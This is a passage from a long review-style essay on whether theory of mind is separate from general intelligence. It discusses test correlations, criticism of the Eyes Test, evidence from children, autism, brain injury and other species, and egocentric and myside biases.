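(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Controlling for Raven's, the partial correlation is 0.12 between the Eyes Test and the stories, 0.08 between the stories and the director task, and 0.04 between the director task and the Eyes Test. All three are below the value of about 0.14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of this size. Using the corrected correlations gives 0.13, 0.09 and 0.02. Navarro's data therefore show little sign of a "separate construct", although they fit well with her other conclusion, that theory of mind consists of several domains.

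The student data are more compatible with a common ability. Scores on the Eyes Test and the stories correlated at 0.35, and would still correlate at about 0.27 after removing *g*. But the ACT has no equivalent of Raven's matrices, so the remaining correlation may partly reflect abstract reasoning. It may also reflect reading skill and knowledge of words for feelings, which both the Eyes Test and the stories require.

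Other researchers have found the same lack of agreement using different tests. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a wide range of tests to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. According to *Lab Paper Accepted!*, an announcement from Warnell's laboratory at Texas State University, the measures were not related in any of the three groups. Navarro adds that the adults' scores on tests such as false belief, the Eyes Test and understanding implied meaning formed no clear factor, and that there were too few children for a factor analysis. Montgomery and colleagues' results for young adults, mentioned earlier, are consistent with these findings.

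Scores on similar tests do sometimes correlate. Navarro describes a study by Devine and Hughes in which children explained characters' behaviour in the Strange Stories and in silent film clips. A one-factor model fitted their answers well, but so did a two-factor model. Perhaps theory of mind has distinct parts, and tests correlate well only when they measure the same part.

### Recognising emotions

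Recognising emotions may be one such part. In *Emotion recognition ability*, Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who read faces well also read bodies and voices well. In their first study, 284 adults judged whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness was expressed in photographs of faces, moving points of light that traced an actor's body, and short wordless vocal sounds. A model that treated the three skills as unrelated fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.61, while a model with a general factor above the three skills reached 0.96.

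A second study of 218 people added a test in which participants watched film scenes and chose what a character was feeling. The scenes included more complicated mental states than the five basic emotions. The test loaded 0.50 on the general factor, about the same as the tests using faces and bodies (0.53 each) and higher than the one using voices (0.28). The factor therefore extends to a task closer to everyday mind-reading.

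*The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, reports a third study, which compared emotion recognition with a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning in 249 people. The emotion factor correlated with intelligence at 0.55. This is much higher than the 0.19 that meta-analyses found for single tests of emotion recognition, mostly because the study measured a factor instead of a single test. Multiplying 0.55 by the loadings from the second study gives expected correlations with intelligence of 0.29 for faces and bodies and 0.15 for voices.

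Emotion recognition is therefore a much more coherent ability than theory of mind as a whole. It is moderately to strongly related to intelligence, but distinct from it, since a correlation of 0.55 means the two share only about 30% of their variance. Some of the coherence may come from the format, because participants chose from the same five emotions each time, but this is less of a concern because the film test had a different format and still fitted with the others. None of these tests requires working out a false belief, however, so the result may not extend to reasoning about what people think.

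Intelligence did not predict how well people recognised whose face they were looking at, so the link is not simply an advantage that intelligent people have on any test. In a separate paper, *Recognition of facial expression and identity in part reflects a common ability*, Connolly, Young and Lewis found that recognising expressions and recognising identity partly depend on a common ability that is independent of general intelligence and visual short-term memory. To show that theory of mind is separate from general intelligence, researchers would need this kind of result, in which performance on two different tasks is still correlated after they control for intelligence.

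### Does the Eyes Test measure theory of mind?

Coyle, Navarro, and Warnell and Redcay all used the Eyes Test, and critics doubt that it measures theory of mind at all. One worry is that people's answers depend on the options they are given. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* describes an item whose expression people rated as positive on average, although all four options are negative: "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified". Many participants still choose the correct answer, "distrustful", possibly by eliminating the three that seem worse. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that when participants answered without options, only about 40% of responses had even the same valence (positive or negative) as the correct answer.

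Choosing the least bad of the four words in an Eyes Test item is a reasoning task. If many participants do this, the test will correlate more strongly with Raven's, and more weakly with other theory-of-mind tests, than a good measure of theory of mind would. Vocabulary may also contribute. *A multi site psychometric evaluation* (2026) found that people did better when they were more familiar with the words. It also found that on a quarter of the items, people rated one of the wrong words as describing the photograph about as well as the correct one.

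Another criticism concerns how the items relate to one another. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test shows poor psychometric properties* (Higgins, Ross and colleagues, 2022) is based on a large sample representative of the US population, and Higgins and others later found similar problems in nine large samples of people without clinical conditions. *Construct validity evidence reporting practices* (2024), also by Higgins's group, examined the validity evidence reported in 1,461 studies that used the test and criticised the reporting.

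Murphy and Hall, whose meta-analyses the previous section described, defended the test in 2024. They argued that a test is not invalid just because researchers fail to report evidence of its validity. They also thought the critics gave too much weight to how the items fit together and too little to how scores relate to other measures, and that existing evidence of both kinds supports the test. Higgins's group rejected this defense in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2025).

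The critics have the stronger case here, because the question is what the Eyes Test measures, and its correlations with other tests could come from vocabulary or eliminating answer choices rather than theory of mind. Murphy and Hall still have a point about outside measures, since a test can predict something useful even if its items are a mixed collection.

The Eyes Test alone does not explain the lack of coherence among theory of mind tests. In Navarro's data, the director task and the short stories correlate less with each other (0.18) than with Raven's (0.32 and 0.33).

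### What would settle the question

To find out whether theory of mind is one ability distinct from *g*, researchers would need several tests of each supposed part of it, for example three of false belief, three of perspective-taking and three of emotion, as well as a broad set of verbal and non-verbal intelligence tests. Navarro had only one test of each part, so the weak correlation between the director task and the Eyes Test could reflect different abilities or just different formats. If the false-belief tests still correlated well with one another after controlling for *g*, but not with the emotion tests, theory of mind would be several abilities, each partly distinct from intelligence. If all nine tests correlated strongly before controlling for *g* but not after, theory of mind would be one ability and not separate from intelligence.

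The case for a distinct ability would also be stronger if theory of mind scores predicted something about people's social lives after controlling for *g*. *Measuring Individual Differences in Measures of Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports a loosely related test, using students' liking for the humanities. Eyes Test scores correlated with this liking at 0.11, and controlling for *g* barely changed the correlation, though it was no longer quite statistically significant. Students' ratings of their own empathy did not correlate with their Eyes Test scores, so self-reports are unlikely to be a good substitute for observing how people treat one another.

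Control tasks could remove much of the remaining doubt. Navarro's participants also did a version of the director task with no director, in which they had to ignore any object in a slot with a red background. This version requires much the same memory and self-control but no thought about what anyone else can see. She did not include these scores in her models. If people who do better with the director than without one also do better on a false-belief test, general reasoning and self-control would be a less likely explanation for the link between the two tasks.

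## Where one ability changes without the other: childhood, autism, brain injury and other species

Psychologists also study young children, autistic people, patients with brain injuries and other species to find out whether theory of mind can exist without intelligence, or the reverse. In these groups, one ability may be immature, impaired or missing while the other is not. Scores from healthy adults can't show this because healthy adults have lost neither ability.

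### What a double dissociation proves

A double dissociation is a pair of patients with opposite dissociations. Suppose that after a stroke, Paul fails false-belief stories but solves Raven's matrices as well as ever, while Rita fails the matrices but follows the stories. The argument from these patients to separate mechanisms has four steps:

1. Every task depends on a set of mental processes, and damage to any process that a task needs will lower the score on that task.
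2. Paul's stroke lowered only his story score, so it damaged something that the stories need and the matrices do not.
3. Rita's stroke lowered only her matrices score, so it damaged something that the matrices need and the stories do not.
4. Each task therefore needs at least one process that the other can do without.

This conclusion leaves room for a lot of overlap. The two tasks could share nine processes out of ten and still produce both patients.

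One objection is that the tasks may differ in difficulty. Even two patients with opposite patterns can mislead if scores on one task fall faster than scores on the other. Suppose Paul and Rita had these scores instead:

| Patient | Stories | Matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | 40% | 60% |
| Rita | 90% | 80% |

Paul does better on the matrices than on the stories, and Rita shows the opposite pattern, yet a single mental resource could explain all four scores. Rita may just have more of it, and story scores may drop more steeply than matrix scores as it declines. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the patients with each other on each task. If both scores rise with the same resource, Rita's higher story score means that she has more of it than Paul. If Paul also beat Rita on the matrices, he would have to have more of it than she does, so a single resource could not explain both results.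 In a convincing double dissociation, each patient beats the other on one task by more than luck could explain.

The argument also assumes that an injured mind works like a healthy one with a part missing. That is plausible for someone who has a stroke at fifty, but less so for a child who has had trouble with one ability since birth, because the child may have developed other abilities differently or learned to pass the test another way.

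Patients who have lost both abilities are less informative, because the injury may have damaged either one process that both abilities need or two separate processes (Apperly, Samson and Humphreys, 2009, *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development*).

### Children: learning about beliefs and using the knowledge

Few studies of young children measure *g* itself. Most measure language or executive function, the processes that control goal-directed behaviour, such as working memory, switching between tasks and holding back impulses. Language and executive function both overlap with what intelligence tests measure.

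Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007) pooled 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven and found a correlation of about 0.43 between language and false-belief understanding. Early language predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association that was similar across cultures. Better early executive function predicted better false-belief scores later, but early false-belief scores did not predict later executive function.

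Children with a language disorder also do badly on theory-of-mind tests. In a meta-analysis of 17 studies, they scored 0.98 standard deviations below others of their age (*Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind*, Aalborg University, 2016). If scores follow a bell curve, the average child with the disorder scores lower than about 84% of other children.

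One piece of grammar, the complement, may matter. In "Miriam said that she baked the bread", the complement is the part after "said", and the whole sentence can be true even if Miriam baked nothing. A complement can also describe a false belief, as in "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". Three-year-olds often misunderstand such sentences. If they are told that a woman said she found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse, and are then asked what she said she found, they answer "mouse".

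De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, followed 258 children aged three to five over several months. At the start, vocabulary, self-control and understanding of complements all contributed to false-belief scores. By the last test, understanding of complements was the main direct influence, although vocabulary and self-control had helped children reach that stage. The role of complements may depend on the language, since studies of Cantonese-speaking children suggest that they do not need to master complements before they can reason about false beliefs. The wider link with language also appears in Mandarin. Li and Leung (2024), in *The roles of language and executive function*, tested 160 Mandarin-speaking children and found that language predicted both first- and second-order false-belief scores after they controlled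 for age and executive function.

These results don't show whether a child needs language or executive function to acquire an understanding of belief, to use that understanding, or both. Apperly and colleagues compare the mind to a building, which needs scaffolding only during construction but needs cement afterwards too. A shortage of either slows the work, so someone who only watched the construction could not tell which one the finished building needs.

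Some of young children's difficulty with false-belief tasks is probably in using an understanding they already have. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (2001) notes that researchers had found conditions under which children do better, and some evidence of false-belief understanding at three. Some experiments suggest that infants in their second year look longer when a person acts in a way that doesn't fit that person's false belief, which would mean the understanding comes well before good executive function. But de Villiers and de Villiers report that many laboratories have failed to replicate the infant findings, so those results are weak evidence.

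Adults who have lost grammar provide a better test. Apperly and colleagues describe PH, a man with damage to the left side of his brain who could no longer understand sentences with complements about someone's false belief. He made only one error on first-order false-belief tasks that used no language. He made none on the following second-order task:

- A man shows a helper which of two identical boxes holds a green object. Neither PH nor a second woman, the searcher, can see which box it is.
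- The helper pretends to leave the room, and the man swaps the boxes. PH can see that she is still there, but the searcher cannot.
- The helper pretends to return and points to a box.
- PH has to predict which box the searcher will choose. She wrongly thinks that the helper missed the swap, so she will choose the box that the helper did not point to.

Another laboratory had reported two similar patients. Adults with severely impaired grammar can evidently reason about beliefs, and about beliefs about beliefs, though children may still need grammar to learn how to do so.

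Adults still seem to need executive function for theory of mind. In one experiment by Apperly and his collaborators, healthy adults read one sentence saying that a man thinks the object on a table is red and another saying that it is really blue. They then judged whether a picture matched what they had read. They were slower and made more mistakes than when the two sentences were about different objects. Keeping a false belief and the truth apart takes effort, even for people who have been told what the belief is. Adults who make more egocentric errors in a computer version of the director task also tend to do worse on separate tests of executive function.

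If language mostly helps children acquire theory of mind, the two could correlate strongly in childhood, and a stroke could still impair an adult's language without impairing their theory of mind. People who lose executive function should make more errors about other minds at any age if reasoning about other minds depends on it.

### IQ and false belief in children

Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues (2008), in *Can only intelligent children do mind reading*, gave IQ and theory-of-mind tests to children aged 8 to 11 from mainstream and special schools in southern India. They assessed 105 children, and 95 completed the study. The correlation between IQ and theory of mind was not significant (−0.14), and the researchers concluded that mind-reading is an independent ability.

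Rajkumar and colleagues' result depends on how they calculated the theory-of-mind score. Children arranged sets of four pictures into stories that involved false beliefs, mechanical events or everyday social routines. Scores on the false-belief stories correlated with IQ at 0.70, and average scores on the other stories correlated with IQ at 0.77. The researchers subtracted each child's average score on the other stories from their false-belief score and used the difference as the measure of theory of mind.

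Subtracting one score that tracks IQ from another almost guarantees a low correlation. With the standard deviations (1.49 for the false-belief stories, 1.59 for the others and 1.29 for the difference), the correlation between IQ and the difference must be:

(0.70 × 1.49 − 0.77 × 1.59) / 1.29 = −0.14

This matches the published figure exactly. Intelligent children did better on the false-belief stories, and the null result means only that their advantage was about the same on the other stories.

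A partial correlation is a better way to allow for general skill at ordering pictures. The three standard deviations imply that the two story scores correlated at 0.65. Controlling for the other stories then gives a correlation between IQ and false belief of:

(0.70 − 0.77 × 0.65) / √((1 − 0.77²)(1 − 0.65²)) = 0.41

This figure is probably too high, because scores on the other stories contain random error, so controlling for them removes too little. The children's IQs also varied almost twice as much as in the general population, which strengthens correlations. Even so, the data do not support the claim that theory of mind is independent of general intelligence. The difference score is also a doubtful measure of theory of mind, since children who did better on the social part of the IQ test tended to have lower difference scores (a correlation of about −0.3).

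Osterhaus, Putnick and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind and diverse intelligences in 4-year-olds*, used a factor model instead. They gave 115 German four-year-olds three false-belief tasks, a counting game and parts of a Wechsler intelligence test, and asked the mothers about their children's communication and social skills. A model with a single general factor fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.79, while a model with three correlated factors reached 0.96. The table gives the correlations between the factors.

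| Factors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Verbal and numerical-spatial | 0.70 |
| Verbal and social | 0.66 |
| Social and numerical-spatial | 0.37 |

False belief loaded on the social factor at 0.60, so its correlation in the model is 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.40 with the verbal factor and 0.60 × 0.37 = 0.22 with the numerical-spatial factor. The children were almost exactly the same age, so age differences can't have produced these correlations.

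Osterhaus and colleagues conclude that understanding false beliefs belongs specifically to social intelligence. Moving it to the numerical-spatial factor lowered the model's fit to 0.91, which is good evidence that it doesn't belong there. But moving it to the verbal factor gave a fit of 0.95, hardly different from the preferred model's, so the evidence against placing it there is weak. The link between the verbal and social factors may also be overestimated, since mothers' ratings contributed to both.

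Neither study shows that theory of mind develops independently of intelligence. Four-year-olds who are good with words often do well on false-belief tests, while skill with blocks and numbers is a much weaker predictor of success.

### Autism

Autism has long been the best-known candidate for a selective problem with theory of mind. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne task to three groups of children. All of the children correctly said where the marble really was and where Sally had put it. They differed on where Sally would look:

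| Group | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Typically developing preschoolers | 23 of 27 |
| Children with Down syndrome | 12 of 14 |
| Autistic children | 4 of 20 |

The autistic children had higher mental ages (the age at which an average child gets the same test score) than the children with Down syndrome on both verbal and non-verbal tests, so low general ability could not explain why most of the autistic children failed.

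Four of the autistic children passed, however, and many older autistic people do too. In 1995, Francesca Happé pooled data on 70 autistic people to find out what distinguished those who passed. Autistic people had an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about nine, compared with about four for typically developing children.

Autistic people may acquire the same understanding as other people at a later age, or they may use general reasoning to compensate for a specific difficulty. Someone could pass the Sally-Anne task with the rule "people look for things where they left them", without thinking about Sally's mind. If autistic people compensate in this way, intelligence should predict their theory-of-mind scores more strongly than it predicts other people's.

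Wong, Boulton and colleagues (2025), in *Executive Function and Social Cognition Performance Predicts Social Difficulty for Autistic Adults*, tested 305 autistic people aged 16 and over. After controlling for age and sex, which made little difference, IQ predicted scores on the Eyes Test (standardised coefficient 0.38) and on a test of social blunders (0.37). Both are higher than the average correlation of 0.24 in Baker and colleagues' meta-analysis of the Eyes Test. But Wong and colleagues estimated IQ from how well people pronounced 50 difficult words, so the coefficients may partly reflect vocabulary.

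By contrast, *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test in Autism-Spectrum Disorders* (2018), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that autistic people with higher non-verbal IQs tended to score lower on the Eyes Test. In Wong's sample, executive function explained only a further 0.4% of the differences in scores on the Eyes Test and 2.1% on the social blunders test. Compensation remains plausible for false-belief tasks, where people can find the answer by following a rule, but these results offer little support for it on other tests.

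Executive function may matter more in childhood. Wong and colleagues describe work by Elizabeth Pellicano in which some autistic children aged four to seven had intact executive function but failed false-belief tasks. In a later study, executive skills at age five predicted theory of mind three years later, but early theory of mind did not predict later executive skills. Good executive function is evidently not enough for theory of mind, though it may help children develop it.

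Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) reject the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They argue that important findings have failed to replicate, that different tests give inconsistent results, and that the scores do not explain autistic traits or social behavior. They also deny that the difficulty is unique to autism. Results for children with language disorders support them on this point, and deaf children with delayed language are also often late to pass false-belief tasks.

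Wong's results on social behaviour are somewhat more favourable to the tests. Autistic adults with higher Eyes Test scores had fewer social difficulties in a clinician's assessment, even after controlling for IQ and verbal fluency. The association was small. A score one standard deviation higher went with a difficulty rating about 0.2 standard deviations lower.

The sociologist Damian Milton raised a different objection in 2012, which he called the "double empathy problem". He argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences differ, so the failure is mutual. This is a serious criticism of tests like the Eyes Test, in which the correct answer is the one that a mostly non-autistic group agrees on. It has less force against the Sally-Anne task, because the correct answer follows from the story.

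The 1985 result still shows that people can fail false-belief tasks for reasons other than low general ability. But autism affects development from the start, and language explains part of the delay, so the result doesn't show that autistic people have lost one mental component and kept the rest.

### Williams syndrome

To complete a double dissociation, researchers needed people with low general intelligence and good theory of mind, and people with Williams syndrome seemed to fit. Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability and great difficulty with spatial tasks. People who have it also tend to be talkative, interested in faces and friendly to strangers. In 1995 Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found that many of them did well on theory-of-mind tasks, and suggested that this ability was relatively spared.

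The case weakened when researchers used better comparison groups. In 2000 Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan compared children who had Williams syndrome with children of similar age, IQ and language ability who had other intellectual disabilities. Those with Williams syndrome did no better on false-belief tasks. The earlier participants had been older, and many people with an intellectual disability eventually pass such tasks, as most of the children with Down syndrome did in 1985. A child can also be sociable without understanding what others believe, and may warmly approach a stranger without realising that the stranger is lying.

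### Brain injury

Studying adults who had a normal theory of mind before a brain injury avoids some of the problems of studying developmental conditions. Apperly and colleagues describe a man known as WBA, whose injury mainly affected the right frontal lobe and impaired his executive function. On a video version of the Sally-Anne task, he did worse than chance because he usually chose the object's real location, as three-year-olds do. He could still follow similar videos that involved no false belief.

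WBA then did a task in which he did not know where the object was. He had to find it from a clue given by someone whose belief might be false, so his own knowledge could not interfere. This time he scored above chance. He could still work out a false belief, but he often could not set aside what he knew. On a standard false-belief test, this would have looked like a loss of theory of mind.

Three patients in another group of twelve had a different problem. They failed the version in which they did not know the object's location, but performed perfectly on control trials with similar memory demands. All three had damage around the left temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. They also failed a similar task about an out-of-date photograph, so their problem was not specific to reasoning about minds.

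One of the three, PF, later saw a pizza box that turned out to contain a passport, which someone then swapped for scissors. She had to say what a character who had seen only the passport would think was in the box. PF often said "pizza", and almost never "scissors", the egocentric answer. After a short break she made no more errors. Apperly and colleagues suggest that she could represent beliefs but had trouble recognising when to do so and which information mattered.

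These patients' failures came from problems with processes that other tasks also require, so none of the patients lost only theory of mind.

Studies of larger groups have compared theory of mind with fluid intelligence directly. An ordinary IQ score is not enough for this, because IQ tests measure crystallised as well as fluid intelligence. *Binet's Error* gives this as the neuroscientist John Duncan's explanation of why frontal damage often leaves IQ unchanged. A patient may keep an excellent vocabulary while losing the ability to solve new problems.

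Maria Roca, Duncan and others therefore examined which deficits from frontal injury remain after adjusting for fluid intelligence. They compared each patient's score with the score expected of a healthy person with the same fluid intelligence. Suppose that healthy people score two points lower on a theory-of-mind test for every ten points lower they score on a matrices test. If a patient scores ten points lower on matrices and six points lower on theory of mind, fluid intelligence accounts for two of those six points, leaving a deficit of four that it does not explain.

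Their 2010 study of frontal patients divided the tests into two groups. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, by the same research group, reports that fluid intelligence fully explained the deficits on several classical executive tests, including sorting cards by a changing rule and listing as many words as possible, but that deficits in multitasking remained after accounting for it. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* adds that deficits in social cognition generally remained too, as did the deficit on the social blunders test in patients with multiple sclerosis. The group has found this pattern in several other conditions, including Parkinson's disease and bipolar disorder.

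This is the best evidence from brain injury that theory of mind depends on something besides fluid intelligence. It has limits, however:

- Fluid intelligence tests contain random error, so adjusting for them removes too little. Some of the remaining deficit may still come from fluid intelligence.
- Multitasking deficits also remain. The missing process could be one that both multitasking and social understanding need, such as keeping track of several goals in an unstructured situation.
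- The classical tests do not always behave as Roca's group found. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients still did worse than healthy people at listing words and at naming the ink colour of printed colour words after adjusting for fluid intelligence.

The opposite pattern, with fluid intelligence lost and theory of mind preserved, has less support. Apperly and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Bird and others in which false-belief reasoning was preserved despite substantial impairment in planning and word-listing. Since fluid intelligence explains much of the word-listing deficit in Roca's patients, this result could complete a double dissociation. But planning and word-listing are narrow measures of general reasoning, and the reasoning that remained may have been enough for simple false-belief tasks.

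Brain imaging also suggests a partial separation. Many kinds of demanding tasks activate the multiple-demand network, a set of regions mainly in the outer parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* that earlier work linked damage in this network to a loss of fluid intelligence, and that this loss predicted deficits on several classical executive tests. Deficits on a more lifelike task did not follow this pattern.

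Stories about false beliefs, compared with stories about outdated photographs, activate a largely different set of brain regions, mainly the temporo-parietal junction on both sides and the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Several of these regions belong to the default mode network, which usually becomes less active when people concentrate on a demanding puzzle.

Different locations do not prove that the abilities are independent. A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. The story comparison also cancels out whatever the two kinds of story share, including memory and general reasoning, so the imaging results show what belief stories require in addition to what photograph stories require. WBA's errors show that damage outside the areas identified by this comparison can cause a person to fail on beliefs.

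### Other species

Comparisons between species use the same logic as comparisons between patients. If one species does better than another on one task and worse on a second, a single general ability can't explain both results.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%, and the orangutans scored 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding what a person was trying to do, the children scored about 74% and both ape species about 35%.

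Children this young usually fail explicit false-belief tasks, so the study did not compare full theory of mind. The experimenters were also human, which may have given the children an advantage. Still, the results suggest that early social skills can differ greatly between species with similar physical reasoning.

*A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) looked for a general factor in 99 animals from seven species, including chimpanzees, gorillas, spider monkeys and macaques. The 17 tasks tested memory, self-control, keeping track of food as cups changed places, and choosing the cloth or string attached to food, but none tested theory of mind.

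Differences in the species' overall level accounted for 17% of the variance, and differences in which kinds of task each species was good at accounted for another 17%. Gorillas, for example, were better than spider monkeys at following the moving cups but worse at choosing the right cloth or string. The remaining 66% of the variance was error. Different experimenters tested different species, which could have produced some of the differences between species. When Amici and colleagues analysed only the three monkey species that one person had tested, differences in which kinds of task each species was good at still accounted for 13%.

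General ability appears to play a bigger role in larger comparisons. Amici and colleagues describe one by Robert Deaner and others, in which a single factor accounted for about 85% of the variance among 24 groups of primates. In another, by Simon Reader and others, one factor accounted for more than 65% of the variance among 62 species. Reader's measures included tool use, deception and learning from others, so species that used tools more also tended to show more of these social behaviours. Both analyses combined results from many sources and ignored differences between individuals. This averaging removes much of the error, which makes any factor look more important. Published studies may also favour tasks at which great apes do well.

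Differences between species can show that evolution has changed one ability much more than another, but not how the two vary among members of one species. For example, almost every healthy adult human has language and no ape does, so language may explain much of why humans understand beliefs better than apes do, but having it can't explain why some healthy adults understand them better than others.

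In a second study in 2010, Herrmann and colleagues looked at which individuals did well on which tasks in their original tests. Among the children, physical and social skills formed separate factors. Among the chimpanzees, spatial tasks formed one factor, while two physical and two social tasks formed another. So although the two species differed mainly in social skills, chimpanzees that did well on those two physical tasks also tended to do well on the two social ones.

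A correlation between intelligence and social understanding across species is not evidence that the first improves the second. Amici and colleagues point out that distinct skills can evolve together when the same pressures favour them. Life in a large, changing group, for instance, could favour both coordination with others and the ability to see how things relate. Species would then tend to have both skills or neither, even if improving one did not improve the other.

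## Having a theory of mind and being accurate about particular people

People who fully understand that others can hold false beliefs still misjudge one another. Suppose Helen's new colleague Tom hands in a report two days late. Helen often thinks about what the people around her believe and feel, and she tries especially hard with Tom because she wants him to settle in. She decides he must be mortified, so she doesn't mention the delay to spare his feelings. But Tom thought the deadline was a rough guide. He takes her silence as agreement and hands in his next report late too.

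Helen has the concept of belief, tends to use it, and is motivated to make the effort, but she is wrong about Tom in particular. She would have been mortified in his place, and she assumed he was as conscientious as she is. Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, point out that researchers usually define theory of mind as the ability to represent mental states, but then test whether people infer the right ones. Helen represented a mental state but inferred the wrong one.

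People can also lack the disposition or the motive to work out what others are thinking. The patient PF, described in the previous section, seemed able to represent beliefs but had trouble recognising when to do so. As for motive, Kristi Klein and Sara Hodges asked students in 2001 to work out what a woman in a video had been thinking and feeling. Without payment, women did better than men. When students were paid for accurate answers, both men and women improved and the difference disappeared.

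Nearly all healthy adults have the concept, so having it can't explain why they differ. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill note in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (2026) that nobody has worked out which further concepts the harder tests would require. Yet children who do well for their age tend to keep doing well. Across 76 longitudinal studies, earlier and later theory-of-mind scores correlated at 0.40.

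Apperly and his co-authors argue that the standard tasks hide most of what is involved in working out what someone thinks. A child in a false-belief story might know that his mother always puts chocolate in the green cupboard, and so look there first. We ignore this possibility because we know how such stories work, but real situations leave much more open. In one study they describe, people with the same concepts chose different interpretations of the same picture of a man with his daughter. Of twenty young adults given no context, 60% thought he was focused on what she was saying. Another twenty first read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, and 80% of them thought he was worried about passing on the news. Older adults, also given no context, more often saw him as angry and annoyed.

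### Egocentric error

One common source of error is the curse of knowledge, a bias in which people who know something overestimate how much others know. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners named 3 out of 120.

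In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for the same bias by giving Yale students a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. The students estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Adults would nearly always get the answer right if asked to pick one container, so asking for percentages makes the test more sensitive.

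Students who knew only that Denise had moved the violin from the blue container to another one gave a 23% chance that Vicki would look in the red container and a 71% chance that she would look in the blue one. Students who knew that the violin was in the red container gave 34% and 59%. Vicki knew the same amount in both versions, so the students' own knowledge must have made the difference. The bias appeared only when Vicki had some plausible reason to look where the violin really was. Students who knew that the violin was in a container standing somewhere else did not show the bias.

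These figures probably overstate the effect. In 2014 Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt ran seven larger experiments and estimated that it was less than half the size originally reported.

People make errors more readily when they have to act. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, used a version of the director task in which the participant hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag. The director, who could not know what was in the bag, then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both of them could see. About 71% of participants tried to move the bag at least once, and 46% did so on at least half of these trials. Participants still made this mistake when they believed the director thought the bag held something else.

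*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* attributes some of the errors to the director's scripted instructions. A speaker who knows that she can't see everything would normally be more specific, for example by saying "the cassette tape". Listeners expect this help, and in the experiments they made fewer errors when the director could speak freely. This explains well why listeners don't always check what the director can see. It doesn't fully explain the errors of Keysar's participants, who had packed the bag themselves and had no reason to touch it, however vague the instruction was.

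Intelligence seems to reduce these errors a little. In Navarro's data, people who scored higher on Raven's matrices did better on the director task. Shuhong Lin, Keysar and Nicholas Epley also found in 2010 that people with less working memory were worse at using what they knew about the director's view, and that giving participants something else to remember made them worse at it too. But Apperly and colleagues describe the correlations with working memory and self-control as modest and inconsistent. They suggest that most adults have enough of both for most tasks, so having more makes little difference.

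Intelligent people also tend to know more, which gives them more opportunities to overestimate what others know. In *Children Are Cursed*, their earlier study of three- to five-year-olds, Birch and Bloom found that children misjudged what another person knew only when they knew more than that person. If adults are similar, the best-informed person in a group will overestimate the others' knowledge most often, even if they are better than average at setting aside what they know.

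### Myside bias

Intelligence does even less to reduce myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own opinions or group. In 2007 Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked students to rate disputed factual claims related to their sex, smoking, drinking or religious beliefs. Smokers, for instance, might rate a claim about the dangers of second-hand smoke differently from non-smokers. Across eight comparisons and more than 1,400 students, they found very little evidence that the gap between such groups was narrower among more able students, as it would be if intelligence reduced the bias.

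In another of their experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and about 51% thought Germany should ban it. The difference was as large among students with high SAT scores as among the rest.

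Myside bias affects what people accept, and egocentric error affects what they think other people accept, so a person can show one without the other. A campaigner who dismisses every argument against her position can still accurately predict what her opponents will say in a debate. A lecturer can be fair to both sides but assume that first-year students understand terms they have never heard.

However, both biases involve failing to step outside one's own point of view. Stanovich and West's results show that very able people don't automatically step outside it, even when they could, but the results don't show that able people misread others.

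### Placing people in a space of minds

Helen was wrong about one of Tom's traits. Conway and colleagues build a general theory from this kind of mistake, proposing that we represent other people as points in a "mind-space" whose dimensions are the ways minds vary, such as suspiciousness, forgetfulness and intelligence. To work out what someone thinks, we combine their situation with their position in the space. In the Sally-Anne story, an average Sally will look in her basket. A very suspicious Sally might expect Anne to have taken the marble, and so go straight to Anne's box. A participant who knew this about her would be right to answer "the box", which is normally marked wrong.

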